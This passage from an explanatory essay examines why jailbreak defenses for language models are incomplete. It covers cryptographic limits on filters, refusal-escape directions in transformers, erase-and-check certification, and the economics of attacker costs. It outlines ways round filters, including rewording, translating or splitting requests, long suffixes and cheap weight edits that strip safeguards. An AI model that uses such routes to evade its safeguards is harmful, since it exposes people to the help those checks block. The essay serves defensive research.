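where O allows for an unknown constant multiplier. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were in base 2, the exponent would be no smaller than n for a formula with 65,536 variables. It would fall to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. Lance Fortnow, one of the blog's authors, predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use to solve such problems.

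The theorems discussed here do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The theorems by Ball's team require time-lock puzzles, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) or public-key encryption to exist. A practical proof that P = NP would undermine all three, because it would make solutions that are easy to check also easy to find. But P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the many results OpenAI released earlier in October bring it no closer to a resolution.

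Discoveries about cryptography itself matter more. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms. The time-lock puzzle above relies on the difficulty of factoring n, as RSA encryption does, so an efficient way to factor such numbers would break the puzzle.

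The proof might still work with a different kind of time-lock puzzle. Cryptographers have also built these puzzles on a version of learning with errors, a problem about geometric grids called lattices, and Ball's team discuss extending their theorem to other puzzles. The companies' findings don't affect the newer US encryption standards, several of which rely on lattices. Anthropic had published separate results on lattices on November 30, which Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author of the theorems about filters, assessed in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She found that a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices would need astronomical resources, and that the research didn't improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice systems.

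So the public results don't refute the theorems about filters. If a later discovery broke time-lock puzzles, one proof that complete filters are impossible would no longer apply, but the discovery wouldn't show how to build such a filter.

### A trade-off inside the transformer

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for limits inside the transformer, the type of network that most language models use. They imagine changing a harmful prompt gradually by altering the numbers that represent its tokens. A refusal-escape direction is a small change of this kind that moves the model towards answering without changing its interpretation of the request as harmful. An ideal model would have no such directions, because its refusal would depend only on whether it represented the request as harmful.

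Chen, Liu and Cao prove that, under certain conditions, a developer can't remove these directions completely. The same attention and MLP components have to cancel the directions on harmful requests and produce useful answers to harmless ones. The proof assumes that the relevant computations are analytic (extremely smooth) across a connected region containing both kinds of request. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small part of such a region, they agree everywhere in it. For example, an analytic function that equals x² between 0 and 1 must also equal x² between 5 and 6. So if cancelling the directions and giving useful answers require the components to behave differently, no setting of the weights can do both exactly.

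The word "exactly" matters because an analytic function can be almost zero at one point and much larger at another. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is about 0.000000002 at x = −1 and almost 1 at x = 1. A model could similarly reduce these directions to almost nothing on harmful requests and still answer harmless ones well. The theorem also assumes that the two requirements conflict, without proving that they do in real models. A small push towards answering becomes a jailbreak only if real text can make it large enough.

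This result is about mechanisms and doesn't apply to a separate output filter. It leaves open how much safety a developer can gain for a given loss of usefulness.

The team's experiments bear on whether attacks share a mechanism. They studied five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters under five kinds of attack, using 100 successful jailbreaks for each pairing of model and attack. Refusal-escape directions accounted for most of the shift towards answering. The most consistent contribution came from what they call the terminal source, the part of the model's choice between refusing and answering that its representation of harm doesn't explain. They suggest that defenders focus on this source.

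This is some support for protecting a shared mechanism, but the method of measurement partly guarantees the result. For each jailbreak, the team defined the direction of answering by comparing the model's outputs with and without the attack, so any successful attack would have to move the model in that direction by the end. The apparent common source could be a late effect of several different failures.

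### What a developer can certify

Some guarantees are possible against a narrow set of attacks. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. A method called erase-and-check runs a filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, so the added text can't get a request past the defense if the filter would have caught that request on its own.

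If the filter catches 95% of a set of harmful requests, the method is guaranteed to catch at least 95% of them when any such ending is added, including endings nobody has invented yet. The guarantee doesn't improve the filter, so the other 5% may still get through.

The number of versions the filter must check rises quickly if the attacker can put the extra text elsewhere. The table is for a 100-token prompt and a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless versions. The figures in the last column are calculated as if the filter's mistakes were independent.

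| Where the attacker can add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 21 | 2.1% |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ | Nearly all |

Real over-refusal would probably be lower, because versions of the same prompt are similar and the filter would tend to judge them all the same way. But cutting words can also make a harmless request look worse, as when "How do I kill a Python process?" is shortened to "How do I kill a".

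The certificate doesn't cover attackers who reword the request, translate it, split it into harmless parts or change the model's weights. It also doesn't cover the many jailbreaks that add far more than 20 tokens. The defense is complete for short additions to the end of a prompt, but attackers who use those are only a small part of the problem.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Supporters of incomplete defenses reply that a defense can prevent harm by making attacks too expensive. Locks and passwords work this way. A rough measure is

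cost per useful answer = cost of finding the jailbreak / (number of answers × usefulness of each)

where usefulness is 1 if the answer is as good as an unrestricted model's. Suppose a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find. If the developer blocks it after 10 fully useful answers, each has cost the attacker 10 hours. If it lasts for 1,000 answers, each has cost six minutes. Quick repairs can therefore matter as much as making jailbreaks hard to find, and disguises that halve the quality of the answers double the cost.

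Bounty programmes like those of Cunningham and colleagues give some evidence of how many attempts or hours of skilled work it takes to find a jailbreak. Other useful measures are how many accounts an attacker needs and how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard.

Researchers would learn more by reporting attack success at several computing budgets than by reporting a single rate. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing it would take. They also warn against treating a defense as secure because breaking it takes a modest amount of computing. Breaking good encryption takes more computing power than anyone has, whereas a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours only delays a well-funded attacker. They still accept that filters are useful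 in practice against unsophisticated attacks.

How difficult or expensive an attack must be to deter someone depends on what they stand to gain and how easily they could get the same help elsewhere. A hundred hours of work would deter most people who are just curious, but not a government that wants a weapon. It is hardest to keep attacks difficult or expensive once the weights are public. Arditi and colleagues' edit to the weights cost only a few dollars, and anyone who receives a copy of the edited model avoids that expense too.
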